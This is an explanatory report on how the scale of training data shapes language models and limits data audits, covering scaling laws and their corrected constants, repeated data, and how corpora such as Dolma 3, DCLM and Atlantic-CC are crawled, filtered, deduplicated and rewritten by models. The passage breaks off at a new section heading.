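# How the scale of training data affects what AI models learn and how well they can be audited

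## What training data is and what it means to audit it

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of it is text: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and, increasingly, passages written by other AI models. Developers collect and clean this text with automated programs, then train the model on the result, called the corpus. The largest corpora now hold tens of trillions of words and word-pieces, and people have read only a tiny share of them. The size of a corpus affects both what a model learns and how well anyone, including the developer, can audit the data. A data audit is an attempt to establish what a corpus contains, where it came from or how it affected the model.

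### How a model learns from text

Language models take in text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens are about 75 words. The ratio depends on the language and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so two corpora of 15 trillion tokens may contain different amounts of writing.

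During training the model receives a stretch of tokens from a document and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and does the same at every other position in the document. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write the probability of the token uᵢ as P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the model's parameters. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Developers usually quote the average with its sign reversed, and this average is the loss:

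loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns input into probabilities. They start at random values, and the training program adjusts them repeatedly to lower the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These numbers are all the model retains of its corpus after training, and none is labeled with the documents that changed it.

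This way of learning needs no human labels, because the next token is already in the text. A developer can therefore train on a document that nobody has opened. Corpora could not have grown to trillions of tokens if people had needed to label them, and because nobody needs to, much of their content goes unread.

Developers train AI models in stages that use very different amounts of data. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data, mainly general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it on example conversations, adjusting it towards answers that people or other models prefer, and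 rewarding it for correct solutions in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found no standard definition of the term and proposed defining it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised data with general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that developers use it to improve models' mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling of long documents.

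A modest amount of well-chosen text can measurably change a model. Liu and colleagues trained small models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens. In one version, mathematics made up 12% of the text from about a third of the way through training. After identical fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the largest model had a loss of 0.851 on such problems, compared with 0.942 for a model pretrained only on general web text. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 39% to 43%. Adding instructions, general-knowledge questions or better web pages instead made almost no difference to performance on mathematics. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that auditors who inventory only the pretraining corpus can miss data that changed the model.

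Post-training also makes the source of training data harder to define. To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour. The final model therefore learned partly from the output of other models, each with its own training history.

### Why developers want so much of it

Much of the progress in language models has come from training on ever larger bodies of text. Developers expected these gains because of scaling laws, which are patterns in past training runs that relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a tenfold increase in training computation brings a fairly predictable improvement, and this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Scaling laws are based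 on observation, so there is no mathematical guarantee that they will hold for larger runs. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from computation during use, but pretraining corpora have stayed enormous.

Part of the reason is the cost of running a model. One widely used estimate is that a fixed budget of training computation is best spent on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers routinely use many more. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have seen almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The developer pays for training once but pays for computation every time someone uses the model,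 so it can make sense to keep the model small and train it for longer than the estimate recommends.

A staff of 1,000 people would need about 375 years to read 15 trillion tokens once. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 250 words a minute, or about 333 tokens, reading 15 trillion tokens takes 45 billion minutes, which is about 750 million hours, or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more than twice as long.

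This calculation is rough. Source code takes longer to read than a novel, and checking a page's origin or accuracy takes much longer than reading it. But even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, no one could read the whole corpus. Auditors have to read samples or use search software or other models.

### Three questions for an audit

"What is in the training data?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may want any of three different things.

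- **Content:** what is in the corpus? An auditor might want to know whether it includes a certain novel, how many pages contain medical records, or what share of the text is in Swahili.
- **Provenance:** where did the material come from, and what was done to it? The answer covers the original source, the terms of use, and every later step, such as scanning, translation, filtering or the removal of duplicates.
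- **Effect:** what did the data do to the model? In its strictest form this is a comparison between a model trained on the whole corpus and one trained on the same corpus without the documents at issue.

That strict comparison is rarely affordable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of computation for a single leading training run at about $500 million, so researchers make the comparison with small models or estimate the answer in other ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) also treats inspecting datasets and tracing outputs to training examples as separate problems. For inspection, it points to software that counts how often a passage occurs in a corpus. It describes the tracing methods, known as training-data attribution, as hard to apply at scale and says they often miss some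 of the examples that matter.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how different the three questions can be. Scientists noticed it in published papers in early 2025, although no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) investigated where it came from in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from two unrelated accidents. When someone digitised two journal papers from the 1950s, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in English in two Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

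Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the old papers and looked at how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The hardest question to settle was what the training data contained, because developers had not published full details. The researchers compared what was public about each model's data and identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of downloaded web pages, as the phrase's most likely route into the models.

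None of these findings could have replaced the others. A search of Common Crawl might have turned up the phrase, but not the scanning error behind it or whether any model had learned it. The history of the error does not establish that a developer trained on the affected pages. The completions do not show which documents taught GPT-3 the phrase, or even that the data caused the difference from GPT-2, since GPT-3 was also a far larger model. This was also a favourable case, because the phrase was rare and obviously wrong. A slant spread thinly over millions of ordinary pages would give auditors no such phrase to search for.

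### Who asks, and what they can see

Developers have the most direct interest in auditing training data and the best access to it. Before training, they look for duplicates, private information, harmful material and leaked test questions that would inflate a model's scores. After training, they may want to know which data led to a fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do, and presents attribution as a way for overseers to study how harmful behaviour arises. However, even a developer that holds every document still faces the 375,000 years it would take to read them.

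Outside researchers ask many of the same questions with less information. Van Duijn and colleagues name BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as models whose developers made the whole training process public, including the data. Companies rarely do this for commercial models. Some release the parameters for download but keep the training data private, and others offer access only through a website or a programming interface.

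Rights holders usually want to know only whether the developer used their work. They seldom get to see the corpus, so statisticians have tried to infer the answer from the model itself. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the problem into three tasks: testing whether a single document was in the training data, testing whether a collection as a whole was, and identifying which members of a collection probably were, while limiting the rate of false accusations. Its test cases include copyrighted books, scientific papers and medical question-and-answer records. A test that lets an author detect a book might also let someone else detect a patient's file, and *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that tools for data owners can expose private information in this way.

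Regulators ask about training data on behalf of people who cannot inspect it themselves, and some laws now require developers to disclose information about it. A regulator may need to know whether a developer had permission to use a source (provenance) or whether the data made a product unsafe (effect). A published list of sources would help a regulator check permission but would do little to show whether the data made the product unsafe.

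### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about how training data affects models comes from theory and experiment. Researchers can derive mathematically how fast a model's error should fall as the amount of data grows, if the data have the structure the mathematics assumes. In a controlled training experiment, they train several models that differ only in their data, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance variation must come from the data. These experiments show cause and effect more directly than any other method, but they are expensive, so most are far smaller than commercial training runs.

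The simplest way to audit a dataset's content is to search all of it or read a sample. This can show that something is present and estimate how common it is, but it cannot show what a model learned from it. Auditors can also test a finished model and infer from its behaviour what text it probably saw. These tests can provide strong evidence when a model reproduces a long passage word for word. In other cases they show only how likely it is that the model saw a text, and a negative result does not prove that the text was absent.

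Tracing where training data came from depends mostly on records that developers keep. Their technical reports can describe sources and filters first-hand, but outsiders can rarely check them. Surveys of documentation compare many developers and show what they leave out, so they measure openness, not accuracy. Laws and courts can force a company to hand over information it would not have volunteered, but a law covers only what its wording specifies, and a court's inspection covers only the dispute before it and may stay confidential.

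## How large training datasets are built

DeepSeek trained its 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 110 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At this scale, software makes nearly every decision about which web pages to download, which to throw away and how often to repeat the rest. A few developers have published their software along with counts of what it removed at each step, so outsiders can trace how a web page ends up in a training dataset.

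### Disclosed sizes

| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Gemma 7B | Google | 2024 | 6 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Olmo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | 5.9 trillion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 2026 | 20 trillion (size of corpus) |
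| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) collects the figures for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from *Pretraining Corpus*, a glossary entry by the software company ZeroEntropy, and the Trinity Large figure comes from DatologyAI, which supplied Arcee's data. The list is far from complete. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) puts recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

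OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their flagship models. Google gave a count for its open-weight model Gemma, but not for Gemini. OpenAI never disclosed the count for GPT-4, though ZeroEntropy gives an estimate of 13 trillion or more. Developers of open-weight models don't always provide a count either, and Li and colleagues put question marks beside Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen-2 and Phi-3. Even a published count reveals little about what the data contains. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes the exact composition of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama models as largely unknown.

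Token counts do not always measure the same thing. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it, repeating some documents and leaving out others. It stopped training the larger of its two models after 5.5 trillion tokens. Any of these three numbers could be called "the size of the training data", but an auditor who wants to know what the model was trained on needs the last two.

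### Which pages the crawler fetches

Open pipelines usually start with the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3–5 billion each month. Its crawler fetches only some of the pages it discovers. The operators fix the selection settings in advance, such as a limit on pages per site and a ranking by harmonic centrality, which is high for sites that many others can reach through few links. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

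*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that Common Crawl does not fetch most from the sites that developers of language models would want. Across 5.65 million sites in an early-2024 crawl, the correlation between how much of a site the crawler had fetched and the share of its pages that a quality filter approved was −0.08, which is close to none. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, estimates that the crawler left 58 million good pages unfetched in that one crawl, although it had their addresses. The missing pages come disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories, and sites with addresses ending in .uk account for 23% of them. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, and "good" here means only that a classifier would keep them. Common Crawl also built its broad sample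 of the web for many kinds of user, not for language models in particular.

A page that one crawl misses may turn up in a later one if it still exists. Paris and colleagues model this as repeated draws from a changing population. Each crawl fetches a fraction c of the pages, and a fraction α of all pages, fetched or not, survives until the next crawl. In any round, a page disappears with probability 1 − α, survives after being fetched with probability αc, or survives unseen with probability α(1 − c). A page lasts α/(1 − α) crawls on average, and a share 1 − c of those crawls miss it. If α were 0.9 and c were 0.3, an average page would last nine crawls, and about six of them would miss it.

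Paris and colleagues analysed Common Crawl's records for 2020 to 2025 by web domain. A model that split the domains into two groups fitted the records better than one that treated all domains alike. One group is a stable core that every crawl fetches, and the other is a changing remainder that each crawl only samples. Any one crawl therefore over-represents the core, which is the well-linked part of the web.

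### From web page to text

Ai2's pipeline for building the Dolma 3 corpus is one of the most fully documented. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained on Dolma 3, gives counts for each step. Ai2 started from 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from December 2024, which together contained 252.6 billion documents.

A downloaded page is a file of HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and the text of an article sits in it among menus, adverts and cookie notices. An extraction program tries to separate the article from the rest. Li and colleagues compared three extraction methods by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each and testing it on 22 tasks. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the model scored 20.7 with text that Common Crawl had already extracted, 24.1 with text from a program called resiliparse and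 24.5 with text from another, trafilatura. They chose resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as trafilatura, and Ai2 followed them. Speed therefore decided what counts as the text of a page in two of the best-known open corpora, which is reasonable when there are 200 billion pages to process.

Ai2 then applied a series of rules to remove pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, as well as pages that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated a lot of text, or contained common spam phrases. It also used a small classifier to predict the language of each page and dropped those not classified as English. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

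It is hard to foresee everything a filtering rule will remove. One rule in Li and colleagues' pipeline requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A parts catalogue or a table of measurements can fail this test as easily as a page of spam. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the rule on its own to a sample of Common Crawl and found that it left 50.4% of the tokens. Much of the removed text was presumably in other languages, but the percentage doesn't show how much was useful English.

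### Removing copies

Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, so its archive contains many copies. Ai2 removed them in three passes. The first computed a fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document per fingerprint, which removed two thirds of the remaining documents. The second looked for near copies, such as one article published under two different page headers, using MinHash. This technique condenses the set of short word sequences in a document into a small signature, so that documents with similar sets tend to have matching signatures. The program then compared the matched documents directly, dividing the number of sequences they shared by the number found in either. The third pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but left at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the text but hardly changed the number of documents.

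Ai2 split the collection into 32 parts for the second pass and 57 for the third, and processed each part separately, so copies in different parts could remain.

Ai2 kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each group of near copies. This is a sensible default, but the most recently crawled copy of a newspaper article may come from a site that reposted it. The corpus then contains the article under that site's address, so an auditor who searches by the newspaper's domain will not find it. Deduplication also discards the record of how widely a text had spread.

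### Deciding what counts as good text

After applying rules and removing copies, most recent pipelines use a trained classifier to score the remaining documents. Li and colleagues tried seven approaches and got the best results from one of the simplest, a fastText classifier, which scores a document from its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained their classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. They first tried conventional sources of good text, such as Wikipedia, but settled on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

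"Quality" in the resulting corpus therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. That may well be what a chatbot needs, and Li and colleagues chose the examples because models trained on the pages selected with them scored higher on tests. But the standard exists only as a few hundred thousand examples and the weights a program derived from them, with no written definition that a reader could dispute.

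Other classifiers apply different standards. Ostendorff compared several with GneissWeb, a filter from IBM, by checking whether they gave the same websites high scores. The correlation was about 0.53 for NVIDIA's quality classifier, 0.29 for one designed to identify educational text, and −0.06 for Li and colleagues' classifier. The last figure is so low partly because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on English examples, and it gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English ones. A pipeline that removes other languages first will mostly avoid this problem, but a developer who used the classifier on a multilingual corpus might not notice it.

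Outsiders would also have trouble noticing, because developers typically publish the pages they kept but not the ones they rejected. To see the full range of scores, Ostendorff had to run the extraction and the classifiers himself on the raw crawl files.

### Setting the proportions

Ai2 sorted its web pages into 480 groups, using 24 topics and 20 quality levels. It then worked out how much to take of each topic and how often to repeat the better pages, instead of applying a single quality cutoff.

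To set the proportions, it trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures, about five models for every category of data. It tested them and fitted equations that predict a model's test results from its mixture. Then it searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, under a limit of about four to seven repetitions of any category. The final mix contains about three times as much computer code as the pool did, and four and a half times as much text from a collection of mathematical web pages. The share of general web pages fell from 87% to 76%.

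Ai2's researchers chose the tests and prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code. That choice and the equations determined the amount of text about politics. The experiments on data composition later in this report provide evidence on how much such proportions matter.

Marin, an open project that Held describes, uses a similar method on material that other people had already processed. It began with 152 datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens came from a few producers, including Ai2 and NVIDIA, which had drawn on public archives such as Common Crawl. The project removed 2.13 trillion tokens by deleting copies across the whole collection. According to Held, a portion of such a dataset labeled for training may contain questions from a published test. Marin's software looks for test answers by matching runs of 13 words, and removed another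 13.66 billion tokens that way.

### How much is left

In Ai2's pipeline, about one web document in 80 contributed anything to the final training mix.

| Stage of Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and English filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
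| Used in the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Mohri and colleagues measured the same kind of shrinkage in tokens for DCLM, Li and colleagues' pipeline, which starts from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. In their sample, 28.2% of the tokens remained after the English filter alone. The full set of rules, modelled on an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb, left 13%. After copies were removed and the quality classifier was applied, 2.1% remained. The English filter removes the most tokens, so a corpus like this holds almost no evidence about what the web contains in Swahili or Korean.

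The same paper gives a different figure for the full-sized corpus, about 1% of Common Crawl or 3.8 trillion tokens. But 3.8 trillion is 1.6% of the 240 trillion tokens in the pool, and 2.1% would be 5 trillion. Mohri and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the size of their sample probably accounts for some of it. They ran the filters on about 670 million tokens. A sample that small leaves out most copies of a page, so the program finds fewer duplicates to remove. They also used a different program to split text into tokens. For the real corpus, 1.6% is the better figure. Mohri and colleagues dispute that discarding the other 98% produces better models, which the section on experiments with the amount of data discusses.

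### Books, licensed text and users' conversations

Some training text doesn't come from a general web crawl. Ai2 used its own crawler to collect 238 million PDF files while looking for academic papers. The crawler followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. To find personal information, Ai2 used one language model to check the first page of each document and another to identify the document's type from its first 5,000 characters. Ai2 could then keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers but remove a bank statement with the same details. This step removed 4.9% of the files. It is more careful than a keyword search, but it would miss a medical record in an appendix on page 40.

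Several groups have built corpora that avoid unlicensed text. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes about 2 trillion tokens that are out of copyright or under permissive licences, and names Anthropic among the users. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) reports the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with records of where each came from. Those books contain 242 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer who wants 30 trillion tokens cannot currently get them from collections like these.

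An open licence on a dataset does not always establish that the people who wrote the text agreed. Marin accepts datasets whose creators attach a permissive licence or expressly allow training, but a person who compiles a dataset from a web crawl did not write the pages in it.

Chatbot conversations enter the open pipelines indirectly. Ai2 added WildChat, a collection of a million chats from real users, to the examples of good text for its quality classifier. The chats therefore helped determine which web pages went into Dolma 3, but searching those pages would not reveal the chats' influence. Companies that run popular chatbots have far more conversations than this, and some have bought access to publishers' archives. The open pipelines don't show how much of either goes into commercial models.

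### Text that models write or rewrite

Developers now use language models to generate synthetic text for part of the corpus. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues built a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens for NVIDIA, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in the corpus for Arcee's Trinity Large.

Much of this text is rewritten from existing web pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested various instructions for the rewriting model in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). The four that worked best turn a page into a mathematical problem, a table, a list of questions and answers, or a tutorial. The team also found that a rewriting model of about 1 billion parameters was usually good enough and that larger ones added little. They used one with 1.7 billion parameters to produce FinePhrase, an open corpus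 of 486 billion tokens. If small models suffice, rewriting takes little compute, and the share of rewritten text in training data will probably keep growing.

Models can also choose how to process each part of a document. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and uses a model to choose whether to drop, keep or clean each one. Cleaning may mean deleting advertising or repairing a broken table. For text heavy in knowledge or reasoning, it may also mean adding explanations and relevant facts missing from the original. The first model writes an instruction for the chunk, and a second model, Qwen3-4B, carries it out.

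Of these kinds of cleaning, rewriting makes provenance hardest to trace. A page that has only been filtered still consists of its author's sentences, so an auditor can search for one and look up the page's address. Rewriting changes those sentences, and the model may add facts from its own training data, which outsiders may know nothing about. A single chunk can then mix a claim from a hospital's website with one that Qwen3-4B learned in training or made up. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger of invented facts and used another model to check rewrites while preparing the controlling model's training examples. As they describe the pipeline, however, it does not repeat this check on every chunk of the corpus.

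Some ordinary audit tools also stop working when a model has paraphrased the text. Marin's search for runs of 13 matching words will miss a paraphrased test question, and an author's search for passages of a novel will miss paraphrased passages. Held explains that Marin downloads its data afresh from the original publishers, so if someone opts out of a collection of computer code, for example, their files disappear from later versions of the corpus too. This also means that nobody can rebuild an earlier version exactly. Removal requests are harder to honour when a model has already made a tutorial from a page, because deleting the page doesn't remove the tutorial, and nobody can trace it unless somebody kept a record linking the two.

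Developers could keep such records. In *CuratorKIT*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) released software for post-training data that logs every decision about every example, including the reason for each rejection. They wrote it because existing tools split the work into separate stages, which makes it hard to find out why an example disappeared. A log like this would restore the link between a rewritten document and its source page, but it would not show the source of any facts the rewriting model added.

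### Filters written in plain English

In December 2026, another corpus, Atlantic-CC, brought language models into the earliest steps of the pipeline. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extraction program and the filters with one language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM pipeline and 1.3 times as many as NVIDIA's. Evidently, earlier pipelines discarded much of their data because of the particular rules they used.

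Running a large model on every page of the web would cost too much, so Liang trained three much smaller models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two models with 26 million and 68 million parameters. Together, in a cascade, they matched the large model's decision to keep or discard a page 94.6% of the time. The cascade was used to build Atlantic-CC, which contains 17.1 trillion tokens.

This is partly an improvement for auditors. Anyone can read a plain-English description and argue with it, which they can't do with 400,000 examples of good text. Liang also released the code and models needed to reproduce the data. But the description determines the corpus only indirectly, because the large model interprets it and the small models copy that interpretation imperfectly. Their decisions differ from the large model's on 5.4% of pages, or 54 million pages in every billion. These errors would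 hardly matter if they were random, but they might cluster in a dialect or a type of website that the small models handle badly, and an overall agreement rate would not reveal that. The 94.6% agreement rate also doesn't cover the wording of the pages that are kept. Checking the wording would require comparing the finished text with the original HTML, page by page.

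## What theory predicts about more data

Before they pay for a training run, developers can estimate how much a larger corpus will lower a model's loss. The estimates come from formulas fitted to hundreds of smaller runs, and they help explain why corpora grew so quickly after 2022. But the formulas predict the average error over all text, and a model can learn a lot while that average changes only slightly.

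### The Chinchilla law

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the computing power should make a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

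L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next in a sentence. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants and published them as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

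Ten times the data divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, and doesn't change the other two terms. Going from 300 billion tokens to 3 trillion lowers the data term from 0.25 to 0.13, and going to 30 trillion lowers it to 0.07. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the term by about half as much as the one before.

The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the data. Substituting D = C/(6N), where C is the budget, and setting the derivative to zero gives:

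a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

If the two exponents are equal, this simplifies to D/N = (B/A)^(1/a), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the well-known ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when both exponents are 0.35.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much computation as training Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. The result is convincing, although it compares only two models at that scale.

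### Correcting the constants

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit gave a data exponent of 0.366 and an E of 1.82. With these values, ten times as much data divides the data term by 2.3.

The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new constants give about 20, which matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and found by two other methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The published exponent was rounded from 0.2849, and the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

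It had also made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the chart again and found a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. The best estimate still supports the main advice, which is to increase data and parameters at the same rate.

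The choice of constants matters a good deal for very large corpora. At 30 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.07 with the old constants and 0.025 with the new ones. Both figures are extrapolations, because the constants were fitted to runs of at most 500 billion tokens.

### Why developers go past 20 tokens per parameter

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only in giving the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers exceed it to get a model that is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 100 times the recommended number of tokens.

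The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of what Meta gained by training a small model on so much data. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 2.02. A model trained at the recommended ratio would need about 33 billion parameters and 660 billion tokens to match that. Training the smaller model takes about 5.5 times as much computation, but using it takes only a quarter as much per token. Since processing a token in use takes about a third of the computation of training on it, the smaller model requires less total computation once it has processed about 12 trillion tokens for users, which a popular chatbot can do quickly.

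The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

### Reading the same text again

In the Chinchilla law, every token is new. Developers who run short of good text train on it several times, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the law to cover this. They trained over 400 models and replaced D with an effective amount of data, D′:

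D′ = U + U·H·(1 − e^(−R/H))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and H is a constant, estimated at about 15, that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. With that estimate, four passes over a corpus are worth as much as fresh text 3.7 times its size. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times its size, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

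The experiments agreed with the formula when models made only a few passes over the data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. With many more passes, some models got worse partway through training. The formula cannot represent this because D′ never falls as the number of passes grows.

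The value of repeated data affects how large a model a heavily filtered corpus can train. Mohri and colleagues point out that the DCLM corpus, with 3.8 trillion tokens, is too small for a model with 1 trillion parameters, which would need 20 trillion at the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over the corpus would be worth about 14 trillion new tokens, and six passes about 20 trillion.

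Later work suggests that H depends on the training method as well as the text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in words hidden at random, and found that diffusion models get more out of repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, attribute most of that advantage to the settings used for the ordinary models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on repeated passes through the same 100 million tokens. An ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and a diffusion model 3.60. When they strengthened weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and discourages memorisation, the loss fell to 3.42 for the ordinary model and 3.48 for the diffusion model.

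In experiments with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from extra data. This conflicts with adding the size and data terms together, which predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in small and large models.

### Separate skills under a smooth curve

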